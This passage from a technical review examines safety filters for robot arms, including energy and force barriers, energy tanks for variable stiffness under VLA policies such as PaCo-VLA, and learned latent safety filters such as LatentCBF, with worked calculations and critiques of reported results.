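A hand moving at the speed that the simple estimate allows for a 50 N force limit would reach 74 N if the controller also pushed with 20 N. The table shows how much the speed limit changes with the assumptions.

| Contact, 4 kg arm and 50 N limit | Speed limit at 10,000 N/m | Speed limit at 75,000 N/m |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed surface, no push | 0.25 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
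| 2 kg body part free to recoil, no push | 0.43 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| Fixed surface, steady push of 20 N | 0.11 m/s | 0.04 m/s |

An energy barrier doesn't limit how hard an arm pushes once it has stopped against a surface. The arm's kinetic energy is then zero, so the barrier permits any torque the motors can deliver. In the directional filter's contact test, a Franka arm moved into a soft object, once with the filter and once without it. The filter lowered the estimated peak force from 13.4 N to 10.3 N, but the arm kept pressing with about 9 N in both trials.

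Slowing the hand can increase the force it later applies during contact. Suppose the policy outputs target positions that advance at 0.30 m/s, while the filter holds the hand to 0.09 m/s. By the end of a half-second chunk, the target is about 10 cm ahead of the hand. If the hand is then against a wall, a spring of 1,000 N/m between the hand and the target presses the hand into the wall with about 100 N. The designer therefore also has to limit how far the target can get ahead of the hand, and a limit of 2 cm would keep this force to 20 N.

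### A shield for taking objects from a hand

*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combined an energy barrier with a learned policy. A UR3e, a small industrial arm, had to pick up objects such as a screw from a person's open palm. The policy, trained in simulation with reinforcement learning, outputs small gripper displacements. Its reward included the force on the hand, with a penalty above 50 N.

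The shield converts each displacement into a velocity and smooths it. It then limits the gripper's kinetic energy to 0.30 J, using a mass of 0.93 kg, which caps the speed at about 0.80 m/s. If a command is faster, the shield scales it down without changing its direction.

In simulation, most of the safety came from training. Without the shield, a policy rewarded only for reaching exceeded 50 N in 52% of episodes. Adding the force term to the reward lowered this to 13%, and the final reward, which also favoured smooth motion and smaller steps near the hand, lowered it to 0.2%.

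The team then tested the shielded policy in 360 handovers, with twelve people, five objects, two hand positions and three repetitions of each combination. The force stayed below 10 N in every trial and below 7 N in 95% of them. These results are good evidence that the complete system was gentle in this task, but they don't show how much the shield contributed, because the team didn't run the handovers without it.

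Mulkana and colleagues state that the energy limit guarantees a force below 50 N, but by the spring estimate, 0.30 J can produce 77 N on a fixed surface with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m and 212 N on one of 75,000 N/m. The limit would keep the force below 50 N only if the stiffness were under about 4,200 N/m. They chose 0.30 J empirically rather than from a contact model. The mass also looks low for a gripper with an arm behind it. If the effective mass were 4 kg, the arm would have 1.3 J at the permitted top speed. The low forces in the handovers probably came from the policy's slow approach and from people's hands giving way.

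The robot also reached its targets less accurately than in simulation. In 30 separate reaching trials, it ended within 1 cm of the target only half the time, and some participants moved their hands slightly to help it. Mulkana and colleagues blame differences between the simulator and the real robot, and they also believe the shield suppressed small corrections near the target.

### Predicting force with a smoothed model

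An energy barrier can't control force during a long push. For that, a filter needs a model that predicts force as contact changes. In the usual rigid model, either the gap $\phi$ between two objects or the force $\gamma$ between them is always zero. The force switches on abruptly when the gap closes, so it has no derivative there for a quadratic program to use.

Lee, Kim and Sloth (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics*, use a common way around this, which is to replace the rule by

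$$\gamma\,\phi = \kappa$$

with a small positive number $\kappa$. The force then rises smoothly as the gap shrinks and is slightly above zero even before the objects touch. With $\kappa = 0.0001$, the model gives a force of 0.25 N at a gap of 0.4 mm. At each step, the filter predicts the next force from the slope of this model and finds the smallest change to the command that satisfies the barrier condition for $h = \gamma_{\max} - \gamma$.

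Less smoothing (a smaller $\kappa$) brings the model closer to real contact and made its one-step predictions more accurate, but it did not consistently make the filter safer. In a test with a box in contact with a surface and a limit of 0.25 N, only one of four values, 0.0001, kept the force within the limit, while both larger and smaller values failed. When the robot had to tip a box over an edge, values near 0.0001 violated the limit, but some larger and smaller ones were safe. For a hopping robot, more smoothing was safer throughout the tested range.

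The force in the model is $\kappa$ divided by the gap. Changing $\kappa$ also changes the filter's corrections and therefore the gap, so reducing $\kappa$ can increase the force. For example, the force rises if $\kappa$ falls by half but the gap shrinks to a third. So a designer can't find a safe value of $\kappa$ by reducing the smoothing until the predictions look good.

To remedy this, Lee and colleagues simulate many short runs near the force limit before using the filter and record how far it underestimates the next force. They then make the filter keep the predicted force lower by a margin based on these errors. If the real errors never exceed the margin, the barrier condition holds for the smoothed model. The table gives the peak force in each of the four simulated systems as a percentage of its limit.

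| System | No filter | Filter | Filter with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box in contact with a surface | 121% | 100.1% | 99.9% |
| Pushing an object on a plane | 133% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Tipping a box | 121% | 100.3% | 98.3% |
| Hopping robot | 108% | 100.9% | 94.0% |

The ordinary filter exceeded every limit, but by less than 1%. The margin removed all the violations. It also let the robot tip the box and let the hopper cross the terrain; both attempts failed with the ordinary filter. Each result comes from a single run without random variation, so the success rates are unknown.

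The proof covers only smoothed forces, which differ from those in real contact. To cover that difference, the filter would need a second margin, which Lee and colleagues derive but don't test. This margin equals the effective mass times the possible error in the velocity after contact, divided by the time step. For an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg, an error of 5 cm/s and a time step of 10 milliseconds, the margin would be 20 N, or 40% of a 50 N limit.

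### Gripping hard enough, but not too hard

A robot holding a glass needs a lower limit on force as well as an upper one. Suppose the glass weighs 300 grams and two fingers hold it from the sides. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 2.9 N to keep it from slipping. If the glass is wet and the coefficient drops to 0.2, the minimum is 7.4 N. If the wet glass might break above 5 N, the robot can't safely grip it from the sides and has to support it from below.

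*Learning Stable In-Grasp Manipulation in a Non-Dropping Action Space* (Doan, Arita and colleagues, 2026) enforces both limits for each fingertip of a simulated Shadow Hand, a five-fingered robot hand. The hand must move or turn an object without letting go of it. A conventional controller maintains the grasp, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning sets the gains that determine how strongly the fingers move the object. A filter estimates the fingertip forces from the joint torques, treating the fingers as stationary. If a force would fall outside its range, the filter changes the policy's gains as little as possible to keep it within range. The filter can reduce the gains to zero, which leaves only the grasp.

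In the turning task, the hand never dropped an object while the policy was learning. Ordinary end-to-end learning dropped objects 3,138 times on the same task and 12,317 times on an easier version, where it appears to have trained longer. This comparison exaggerates the filter's contribution because end-to-end learning also lacked the conventional grasp controller.

A fairer test kept the controller and replaced the filter with a penalty. The hand had to move an object to a series of positions. With the penalty, it dropped objects during training, and the policy reached about 33 successes in a row before its performance collapsed. With the filter, the policy reached 44 in a row and the hand dropped nothing. The policies trained with a penalty had learned to release the object briefly and catch it again, which often worked but sometimes failed.

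The filter allows small violations but penalizes them heavily, so that the quadratic program always has a solution. Its force estimate also ignores the fingers' motion. Doan and colleagues compensate for both by setting stricter limits. They randomized friction and added sensor noise and delays, but haven't tried the method on a physical hand. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) used force barriers on a real robot in *Robust Adaptive Safe Robotic Grasping with Tactile Sensing*. They estimated the forces with touch sensors in the fingers and gripped several objects, including fragile laboratory glassware.

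### Moving these filters beneath a VLA policy

None of the three main studies used a VLA policy. ContactRL and the grasp-force filter worked with small reinforcement learning policies, each trained for one kind of task, and the smoothed-contact filter corrected a conventional controller that followed a planned path. The Franka experiments with directional energy used a spring-like controller, although Zanella and colleagues point out that the same filter could supervise a learned one.

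The energy barrier should be the easiest to transfer to VLA-driven robots. It needs a model of the arm but not of the policy, and the Franka tests already used the two rates typical of VLA systems, with new targets at 30 Hz and torques at 1 kHz. The energy limit would hold for any policy's commands as long as the arm model is accurate and the motors can brake hard enough. It is not yet known whether the policy would still finish its task at the lower speed this limit requires.

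The smoothed-contact filter would be much harder to use. It needs the shape, mass and friction of everything the robot touches, and its margin comes from simulated runs around a known path. A VLA policy has no fixed path, and the robot may touch objects that nobody has modelled.

The main obstacle to the grasp-force filter is that many VLA policies control the gripper with a single number that opens or closes it. The filter would therefore need a gripper that accepts a force limit and measures the force at its fingers. Touch sensors like those Kim and colleagues used could measure this force.

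Some systems manage force beneath or within a VLA policy. *PaCo-VLA* (2026) combines a force limiter with a compliant controller and completed 27 of 30 insertions on a real robot. *ForceDelta-VLA* (2026) trains a small network to correct the policy's motion from recent force readings. Its success rate over nine tasks was 82.2%, compared with 54.4% for ForceVLA, an earlier policy that uses force readings. Its average peak force was also about 26% lower than ForceVLA's, but that comparison includes only successful trials. Forces could be much higher in failed trials, for example if a plug jams or a tool slips.

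## Filtering stiffness and damping instead of motion

Force barriers need an estimate of the surface's stiffness, which a robot rarely has. An alternative for contact tasks is to adjust the robot's own stiffness as the task requires. The policy outputs how compliant the robot should be, and the filter checks that output instead of a motion command. A softer hand presses less hard on a plate for the same target position below the plate's surface.

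No single stiffness suits a whole task. A robot wiping a whiteboard should be stiff along the board, so that it follows the path, and soft perpendicular to it. *CompVLA* (Kim, Ha et al., 2026) trains a VLA policy to output a stiffness for each direction together with the motion. On a real Franka arm, this policy averaged 67.1% success at wiping a whiteboard, tipping a box and pressing a cup dispenser, compared with 31.5% for the π0 policy with a fixed high stiffness. CompVLA sends its predicted stiffness straight to the controller, so a bad prediction takes effect immediately.

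*CompliantVLA-adaptor* adds a partial check. A vision-language model chooses the stiffness about once a second, and a 1 kHz loop cuts it by up to 80% when the measured force is too high. Under a 30 N force limit, average success in simulation rose from 9.86% to 17.29%. But once the force drops, the stiffness can rise back fivefold, and nothing limits the energy this adds.

### Admittance control and passivity

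In admittance control, the robot measures the force on its hand, and software calculates how a chosen mass, spring and damper would move under that force. The arm then follows the calculated motion. The spring-like controller described earlier does the reverse: it measures motion and commands torques, which engineers call impedance control. Admittance control suits arms that accept only position commands. In one direction, its equation is

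$$M\dot v + Dv + Kx = F$$

where $F$ is the measured force, and $x$ and $v$ are the hand's displacement and velocity relative to a reference position. The virtual mass $M$, damping $D$ and stiffness $K$ are numbers in software, so a policy can propose new values at any time.

A system is passive if it gives out no more energy than it has received and stored. With constant values of $M$, $D$ and $K$, the virtual system is passive, because the mass and spring only store energy and the damper only removes it. Raising the stiffness can make it non-passive. Suppose a person pushes the hand 5 cm against a stiffness of 500 N/m, which stores 0.625 J in the virtual spring. If the software then raises the stiffness to 2,000 N/m, the spring holds 2.5 J. When the person lets go, the robot can return four times the energy it received, and the motors supply the difference. If this happens at every bounce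 against a surface, the bouncing can grow.

Passivity is useful because it doesn't require a model of the surface. Califano, Rashad and colleagues explain in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* (2022) that a passive robot remains stable in contact with any passive object. For a robot that isn't passive, there is always some passive object that makes the contact unstable.

To see what a filter has to check, write the stored energy as $V = \frac{1}{2}Mv^2 + \frac{1}{2}Kx^2$ and differentiate it, using the admittance equation:

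$$\frac{dV}{dt} = Fv - Dv^2 + \frac{1}{2}\dot M v^2 + \frac{1}{2}\dot K x^2$$

The first term is the power coming in from outside, and the second is the power the damper removes. The last two terms are the power the software adds by changing the mass and the stiffness. The system stays passive if these last two terms add up to no more than the power the damper removes.

Damping can offset the energy added by an increase in mass, because both terms depend on speed. It can't always offset the energy added by an increase in stiffness, because when the hand presses on a surface without moving, the damper removes no energy, but stiffening the compressed spring still adds some.

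An energy tank solves this with a number in software that rises as the damper removes energy and falls when the controller raises the stiffness. If the number is too low, the controller has to limit or refuse the increase in stiffness. The tank usually starts with some energy so that the robot can stiffen before it has moved.

### The steps in PaCo-VLA

In *PaCo-VLA*, a VLA model proposes a virtual mass, damping and stiffness for each of six directions (three for translation and three for rotation) instead of commanding the motors. It also identifies the target object and the stage of the task, which determines the motion used from a shared set. The proposals arrive at 50 Hz, and a filter running at 250 Hz determines which values the admittance controller may use.

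The filter first clips mass to between 0.1 and 10, damping to between 5 and 500, and stiffness to between 0 and 2,000. For translation, the units are kilograms, newton-seconds per metre and newtons per metre.

Next, it checks whether there is enough damping for any increase in mass. In each direction, the values must satisfy

$$2D - \frac{M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}}}{\Delta t} \ge 2d$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time step and $d$ is a safety margin, set to 2 by default. Suppose the model proposes to raise the mass from 1 to 2 kg with a damping of 50. At 250 Hz, a step lasts 0.004 seconds, so the left side is $100 - 250 = -150$, well below the required 4. The filter raises the damping to 127, which makes the left side exactly 4. If even the maximum damping isn't enough, it reduces the increase in mass.

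The extra damping makes the robot sluggish. Without a spring, a steady push of 10 N would move the hand at 20 cm/s with a damping of 50, but only 8 cm/s with 127. If the model spread the same increase in mass over three steps, or 12 milliseconds, a damping of 50 would be enough, so a slightly more gradual change in the proposal can leave the robot much easier to push.

The filter then charges the remaining increases to the energy tank. The cost is

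$$A = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i [\Delta M_i]_+\,\bar v_i^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i [\Delta K_i]_+\,\bar x_i^2$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ counts increases and ignores decreases, and $\bar v_i$ and $\bar x_i$ are upper bounds on speed and displacement in direction $i$. The filter applies only a fraction $\beta$ of the proposed change:

$$\beta = \min\left(1,\; \frac{E - E_{\min}}{cA}\right)$$

Here $E$ is the energy in the tank, $E_{\min}$ is a floor of 0.5 J, and $c$ is a charge factor of 1.2, so every increase is counted as using 20% more energy than calculated.

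Suppose the model outputs a stiffness increase of 800 N/m in one direction, and the displacement bound is 0.2 m. This increase requires $\frac{1}{2} \times 800 \times 0.2^2 = 16$ J, or 19.2 J with the charge factor. The tank starts at 10 J, with 9.5 J available above its floor, so $\beta$ is about 0.49. The stiffness rises by about 396 N/m, which brings the tank down to its floor.

The rest of the increase has to wait until the damper has removed another 9.7 J. With a damping of 50, this takes about 19 seconds if the hand moves at 10 cm/s, and over half an hour at 1 cm/s, which is a more realistic speed for inserting a plug.

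How much of an increase the filter allows therefore depends heavily on the displacement bound. With a bound of 5 cm, the same increase would require 1.2 J, including the charge factor, and the filter would allow all of it. But the guarantee fails if the hand ever moves farther than the bound from its reference position.

The fraction $\beta$ also applies to the whole proposal, so if the model proposes stiffening one direction and softening another while the tank is at its lower limit, neither change happens until the tank has refilled a little.

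### Force limits and recovery

A force governor, which slows or stops the robot when measured forces get too high, runs alongside these checks. In PaCo-VLA, a sideways force of 15 N cuts the speed to 40%, and 25 N stops the robot. The corresponding limits for torque are 1 and 2 newton-metres. The governor also reacts to forces that last too long and to impacts that raise the force by more than 6,000 N per second. The default settings list no limit on steady force in the direction of insertion, presumably because the robot has to push the connector in.

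The governor can act only on forces the sensor has already measured. At 6,000 N per second, the force rises by 24 N in one 4-millisecond step, so a hard impact can raise it from zero to nearly the stopping limit between two checks.

The filter also rejects proposals that contain invalid numbers, don't match the current task or are more than 0.30 seconds old. It then substitutes a recovery proposal that keeps or lowers the mass, raises the damping and lowers the stiffness. The task can't advance to its next stage until a valid proposal arrives. The recovery proposal draws no energy from the tank, so the robot can become softer even when the tank is at its minimum.

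Lowering the stiffness can cause harm by letting the hand sag further under a load. If the force reading includes the weight of a 1 kg pan, the hand sags by about 1 cm at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and by about 10 cm at 100 N/m.

By the theorem behind the filter, the combined energy of the virtual system and the tank never rises by more than the outside force supplies, apart from a small numerical error. This holds for proposals from any source, even random proposals. The theorem assumes that speed and displacement stay within their bounds and that the virtual system behaves passively between changes. An arm that follows the calculated motion with a delay can still add energy.

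The theorem also uses the hand's motion relative to the reference position, so it doesn't count the energy the robot delivers when that position moves. If the reference position moves into a table, the force grows. The damping margin and the tank don't prevent this, because the mass and stiffness haven't increased.

### How much the filter contributed

PaCo-VLA first tested the filter with 1,000 adversarial proposals. None violated the damping margin after projection (the step that adjusts the values to meet the margin), whereas 50.5% did without it. This mainly confirms that the software works as designed, because the projection enforces the same inequality that the test checks. It provides little evidence about forces on a real connector.

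The team compared three controllers on a real robot, giving each 30 attempts to insert a connector. The "nonsemantic shield" has a filter but gets no information from the VLA model about what the objects are.

| Controller | Successful contact | Successful insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsemantic shield | 16 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Energy tank | 20 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| PaCo-VLA | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

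The improvement over the energy tank is unlikely to be due to chance, but it seems to come from reaching the connector more often rather than from handling the contact better. Once they made contact, both controllers completed 90% of their insertions. No trial reached the force governor's warning limit, so these tests don't show how well the governor works.

In a harder test with an electric-car charging gun, PaCo-VLA succeeded in 17 of 30 attempts and π0.5 in 4 of 30. The two systems differ in the policy's whole interface as well as in the added filter.

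Simulated trials separate the two effects better. In them, PaCo-VLA performed the same tasks as policies that command motion directly but had the projection added. A trial counted as safe if it stayed within the limits on force, torque and the damping margin.

| Policy | Task success, without → with projection | Safety rate, without → with projection | Task success of PaCo-VLA in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
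| OpenVLA | 0% → 0.8% | 73.1% → 82.7% | 24.1% |
| ACT | 6.9% → 8.3% | 100% → 100% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 26.4% → 26.4% | 87.5% → 95.8% | 73.6% |

The projection made π0.5 safer without changing its task success. PaCo-VLA's much higher success must therefore come largely from its interface, in which the model chooses a target and a stage instead of generating the motion. All the policies had only 30 demonstrations to adapt to the task, which probably hurts a policy more if it has to learn the whole movement.

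PaCo-VLA was safe in every trial in these two tests, but not in a separate comparison with conventional controllers, which used 192 simulated trials per controller. Nine of its trials were unsafe (a 95.3% safety rate), compared with one for an energy tank (99.5%) and none for an admittance controller with fixed rules (100%). PaCo-VLA completed the task in 31.8% of trials, compared with 26.0% for the energy tank and 25.5% for the admittance controller, but differences of this size could be due to chance.

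No controller in that comparison violated the damping margin, so all nine unsafe trials must have exceeded a force or torque limit. The robot's safety depends on the source of the proposals, even though the energy guarantee does not. When the team sent random proposals through the same filter in another test, only 79.2% of trials were safe.

### Getting a stuck robot to push harder

Some tasks need more stiffness when the robot meets resistance. *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* (Cufino, Mariniello and colleagues, 2026) studied a Franka arm that had to unscrew a bottle cap and push a metal nut along a groove. A camera can't show how tight the cap is, and a soft controller may be too weak to turn it even if the policy commands the right motion.

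If the robot moves at less than a quarter of the commanded speed for 0.4 seconds, the software gradually raises the stiffness, but only in the direction the policy commands. It keeps the added stiffness while the robot advances and removes it when the policy stops commanding motion. The energy for every increase must come from an energy tank.

In 60 trials per condition, success rose from 52% to 90% without retraining. On the hardest pushing task, the typical peak sideways force was 47.5 N with a controller that was equally stiff in all directions and 18.3 N with the directional method.

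The energy tank never had to block a stiffness increase. It started at 3 J and never fell below 1.88 J. In the pushing task, the added stiffness could reach at most 2,000 N/m and the displacement at most 5 cm, so one full increase could draw no more than 2.5 J from the tank. The experiment therefore shows that directional stiffening works, but it doesn't test what happens when the tank runs out of energy.

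Dinc, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization*, did observe this. They made a Kinova arm switch repeatedly between low and high stiffness. A conventional energy tank ran out after about 15 seconds, and the arm could no longer reach the higher stiffness. Their own method replaces the tank with a quadratic program that lowers the virtual mass whenever the stiffness rises, so that the energy this releases supplies the stiffer spring. With this method, the arm followed the whole stiffness pattern.

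This works only while the hand is moving, because a stationary mass has no kinetic energy to release. *Passive Variable Impedance for Shared Control* (Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method with the same limitation, since it lets the stiffness rise only as fast as the damper is removing energy at that moment. When the robot was pressing against a hard surface, a commanded increase in stiffness had no effect until the robot began to move about two seconds later. A robot stuck on a tight cap would have the same problem, whereas a tank can use energy saved earlier.

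However, a tank can release its stored energy suddenly. When Mühlbauer and colleagues tested a 1 J tank, the arm lurched as soon as they switched on the virtual spring. Later, after a person had pushed the robot's hand until the tank was empty, the spring switched on and off rapidly. PaCo-VLA's fraction $\beta$ should reduce such switching because it lets the filter apply part of a change, but it doesn't spread a large release of energy over time.

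### Passive robots can still cause injury

Califano and colleagues warn that people often confuse passivity with safety. A tank limits the total energy a robot can add, but the robot may release all of it in a fraction of a second. Mühlbauer and colleagues calculate that 1 J is enough to move an effective mass of 5 kg at more than 0.6 m/s, above the 0.25 m/s that they cite as the recommended maximum near people. PaCo-VLA's tank starts with 10 J, which by the same formula could move that mass at 2 m/s. The actual release should usually be much smaller, because the filter deducts energy from the tank for each stiffness increase as if the hand were at its maximum displacement.

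Storing less energy at the start reduces this danger but may leave the robot without enough to finish its task. Zanella and colleagues note that the right amount depends on the task and is hard to estimate in advance. They recommend also limiting power, the rate at which the robot may release the energy.

Like the energy barriers described earlier, a power limit doesn't restrict the steady force of a hand that has stopped moving. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend combining passivity with explicit force limits. Those limits also have to depend on whether the robot should overcome the resistance it meets or yield to it. Cufino and colleagues' software can't tell these cases apart, so it would push harder on fingers trapped against a table, as it does on a tight cap.

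## Learning a barrier for spills and other failures without a formula

The filters for distance, force and energy all start from a formula for $h$. Nobody has such a formula for spilling sweets from an open bag. The bag hides its contents and changes shape, and whether a spill can still be avoided depends on how the robot holds the bag and how fast it lifts it. Tearing cloth and toppling stacks pose the same problem. But a person can label a photograph by whether sweets are lying on the table, and a latent safety filter learns its barrier from such labels.

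### From labelled images to a value

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced the method and tested it on a Franka arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles. They built the filter in three steps:

- They trained a world model, which compresses camera images into a latent state $z$ (a long list of numbers) and predicts the next latent state for any action. The data were 1,000 recordings of random motion, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills.
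- They labelled by hand the images that show a spill and trained a small network, the failure margin $\ell(z)$, to be negative for those images and positive for the others.
- They used reinforcement learning to train a value $V(z)$ and a safety policy that chooses the action with the highest value. This training ran on the world model's predictions, so the robot didn't have to spill any more sweets.

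The value approximately satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\right\}$$

where $z'$ is the predicted latent state after action $a$. If $V(z)$ is negative, either the failure has already happened or every available action leads to it. This is the reachability calculation again, with learned parts in place of the robot model and the hazard's shape. In a simulated test, the robot had to lift a block from between two others, which it could touch and tilt but not topple. In one failed attempt, the margin turned negative at step 28, when the blocks had fallen over, while the value turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

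At run time, the filter predicts the latent state that the nominal command would lead to. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the robot executes the command. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over. With a nominal policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end, the filter cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%. About a quarter of the 15 filtered runs still had a spill, but all but one of these lost less than 5% of the sweets.

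### Why switching at the last moment stops the lift

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found that a switching filter can prevent every spill but still leave the bag on the table. The filter does nothing until the value reaches the threshold, then replaces the whole command with the safety policy's. The safety policy has no task to complete, so it can keep the value high by keeping the bag low. If the nominal policy tries the same lift again, the filter overrides it again.

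Their alternative, LatentCBF, corrects the command as a CBF does. Let $Q(z,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ now and acting as safely as possible afterward. The filter picks the action closest to the nominal command that satisfies

$$Q(z,a) - \epsilon \ge c\,\big(Q(z,a_{\text{safe}}) - \epsilon\big)$$

where $a_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety policy's action, $\epsilon$ is a small allowance for learning errors, and $c$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the safest action scores 0.45, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $c = 0.85$. Every action that scores at least 0.39 is then acceptable, so the filter can reject a fast lift and permit a slower one. In a test with a fixed, unsafe lifting motion, LatentCBF removed the unsafe part and let the bag slide along the table.

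The main hardware comparison used a diffusion policy trained on 215 demonstrations, some with a safe grasp at the open end of the bag and some with an unsafe grasp at the closed end. Each filter had 20 trials from each of three starting positions. The policy always acted unsafely from the first position, always safely from the second, and sometimes safely and sometimes unsafely from the third.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely | Lifted safely, unsafe start | Lifted safely, varied start |
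|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% | 0% | 15% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% | 10% | 5% |
| LatentCBF without a smooth margin | 0% | 62% | 38% | 0% | 15% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% | 100% | 40% |

The switching filter turned all the spills into stalls. It used the same learned value as LatentCBF, so their results differ because of how they apply it. LatentCBF still stalled in 60% of trials from the varied start, because its corrections sometimes moved the arm to positions the diffusion policy hadn't learned to handle. Only 40 of the 60 trials started from a position where the policy was likely to spill, and zero spills in 40 trials is compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 7%.

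### Making the margin smooth

Without a smooth margin, LatentCBF did no better than switching. A classifier learns to give almost the same high score to every safe image and a low score to every failure, with a sudden drop in between, and the value takes on the same shape. If a gentle lift and a violent one both score about 0.9 until just before the spill, the filter does not favor the gentle one until it is too late for a small correction.

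Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues smooth the margin with a gradient penalty, a technique from image generation. During training, they pick a safe latent state and a failed one, choose a random point on the straight line between them, and penalize the margin if its slope there differs from a small target. A second loss term pushes safe and failed states apart, and a third keeps the margin's sign correct, so that zero marks the boundary of failure. The method needs only the labels "failed" and "not failed".

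In a simulated car-driving task, the smoothing penalty cut the margin's largest jump between consecutive steps from 1.2 to 0.17, with no loss of accuracy. With the penalty, the CBF filter's average correction was 45% smaller than the switching filter's. That figure overstates the method's benefit, because the penalty also made the switching filter's corrections larger. The penalty reduced the CBF filter's own average correction only from 1.3 to 1.1.

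A theorem supports the idea by limiting how steep the value can be:

$$L_V \le k\,L_\ell, \qquad k = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}$$

Here $L_V$ and $L_\ell$ are the steepest slopes of the value and the margin, $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1, and $L_f$ is the most by which one step can multiply the difference between two states. If $L_f$ is below 1, $k$ is 1. The theorem requires $\gamma L_f < 1$, so with the robot's $\gamma$ of 0.995, the difference between two states can grow by at most about 0.5% per step. A tipping stack breaks this condition because a tiny difference in the push decides whether it falls. The hardware results are therefore better evidence for smoothing than the theorem is.

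### Judging another policy's actions

Reinforcement learning normally trains the value on the actions of the policy it is improving, which here is the safety policy. That policy may never grasp the bag, so the training data contain few examples of dragging or lifting it. The value can then be wrong for the commands the filter has to check, even when it is accurate for cautious actions.

LatentCBF addresses this by letting the nominal policy choose the actions in half of the simulated episodes. Without this mixing, it moved the arm erratically and spilled in 20% of trials with the fixed lifting motion. However, the mixing also makes the filter depend on the policy used in training. A CBF-QP works with any policy whose commands it can take as input, but replacing the policy above LatentCBF may require retraining the value function.

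### Checking 7,600 actions in 10 milliseconds

The condition on $Q$ is not linear in the action, so the filter can't use a quadratic program. It instead samples actions, scores them and keeps the acceptable one closest to the nominal command. If no sample is acceptable, it uses the safety policy's action.

LatentCBF samples 7,600 commands, arranged as 19 lines of 400, whereas trying ten values for each of the seven numbers in a command would take 10 million samples. Most lines run between the nominal command, the safety policy's action and no motion, and many vary only one direction, such as height. The filter can therefore find a command that keeps the nominal command's sideways motion and reduces its lift, but it can miss safe actions off these lines.

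Scoring all the samples takes 9.6 ms on one graphics card because $Q$ is a small network that evaluates them in parallel. A version that first predicted each action's outcome with the world model took 41 ms for 10 samples and ran out of memory at 50. The fast version depends on $Q$ having learned those outcomes in training.

### Results beneath VLA policies

In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) tested whether learned models can compare actions this way for VLA policies, so far only in simulation. The paper's filter first runs the policy's action chunk in an exact copy of the simulator. If the chunk would break a rule, for example by moving a non-target object more than 5 mm or tilting a carried object too far, the filter tries 15 other chunks from the same policy. If all of them are unsafe, it tries two short lifting motions. On LIBERO-10, a set of long tasks, this raised π0.5's share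 of safe episodes from 70.5% to 94.0% but lowered task success from 88% to 83%.

Learned models were far from able to replace the exact simulator. Bolla trained six critics, networks that estimate the danger of an action, and measured how often they rated an unsafe case as more dangerous than a safe one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Across all situations the best score was 0.864, but a critic that received no information about the action did equally well. When comparing 16 action chunks from the same situation, the critics scored between 0.551 and 0.560, which shows that they had learned to recognize dangerous situations but not to choose a safe action.

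This is a serious concern for latent CBFs, which depend on such comparisons. The comparisons are possible, though, since LatentCBF made useful ones for a single task and policy. Bolla's critics also had few examples to learn from, because only 1,641 of the 46,202 decisions in the training data included both safe and unsafe chunks.

Even the exact simulator needs accurate object positions. Errors of about 3 mm removed 70% of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10. When the first chunk was unsafe, the search took 5 to 8 seconds, although the robot moves for only a quarter of a second before the next decision. A simpler version skipped the other chunks and tried only the two lifting motions, and its safety gain was within 4 points of the full filter's. One good fallback may therefore help more than ranking many candidates.

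Zhong and colleagues use a learned world model only to rank the chunks that a separate geometric check has already approved. A wrong prediction can make the robot choose a worse chunk, but it can't override the geometric limits. The method guarantees nothing about spills, because the geometric check doesn't cover them.

### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

The proof for an ordinary CBF doesn't apply to a learned $h$, because the world model, the margin and the value may all be wrong. Conformal calibration gives a statistical guarantee instead. It scores unsafe actions held back from training and sets the filter's threshold to accept only a small chosen share of them, such as 2%. If a new unsafe action comes from the same distribution, the probability that the filter accepts it is at most that share.

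A 2% limit needs at least 49 held-out failures, and a 0.1% limit needs 999. For the bag of sweets, each failure would be a real spill. The limit also applies to each unsafe action separately. If a policy proposes 20 unsafe actions per episode and the errors are independent, a filter that accepts 2% of them will let at least one through in about a third of episodes.

A filter can perform well on average and still almost never detect a particular hazard. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball in a maze with a block that only the camera could detect. They calibrated each filter to accept 2% of unsafe actions.

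| Latent state used by the filter | Unsafe actions accepted | Unsafe actions accepted when the block was the hazard | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the planner's world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| From a separate network trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The planner's world model had discarded the block when it compressed the images. The filter still met the overall limit because most unsafe actions involved the walls. A designer should therefore measure the error rate for each kind of hazard and consider training a separate network for safety.

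The calibration data must also resemble what the robot meets in use, but a filter moves the robot into new situations. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) adjust the filter while the robot is working. They compare each predicted latent state with the one computed from the next camera image. Recent errors set the radius of a region around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest value in that region. This makes the filter more cautious when the world model's predictions get worse.

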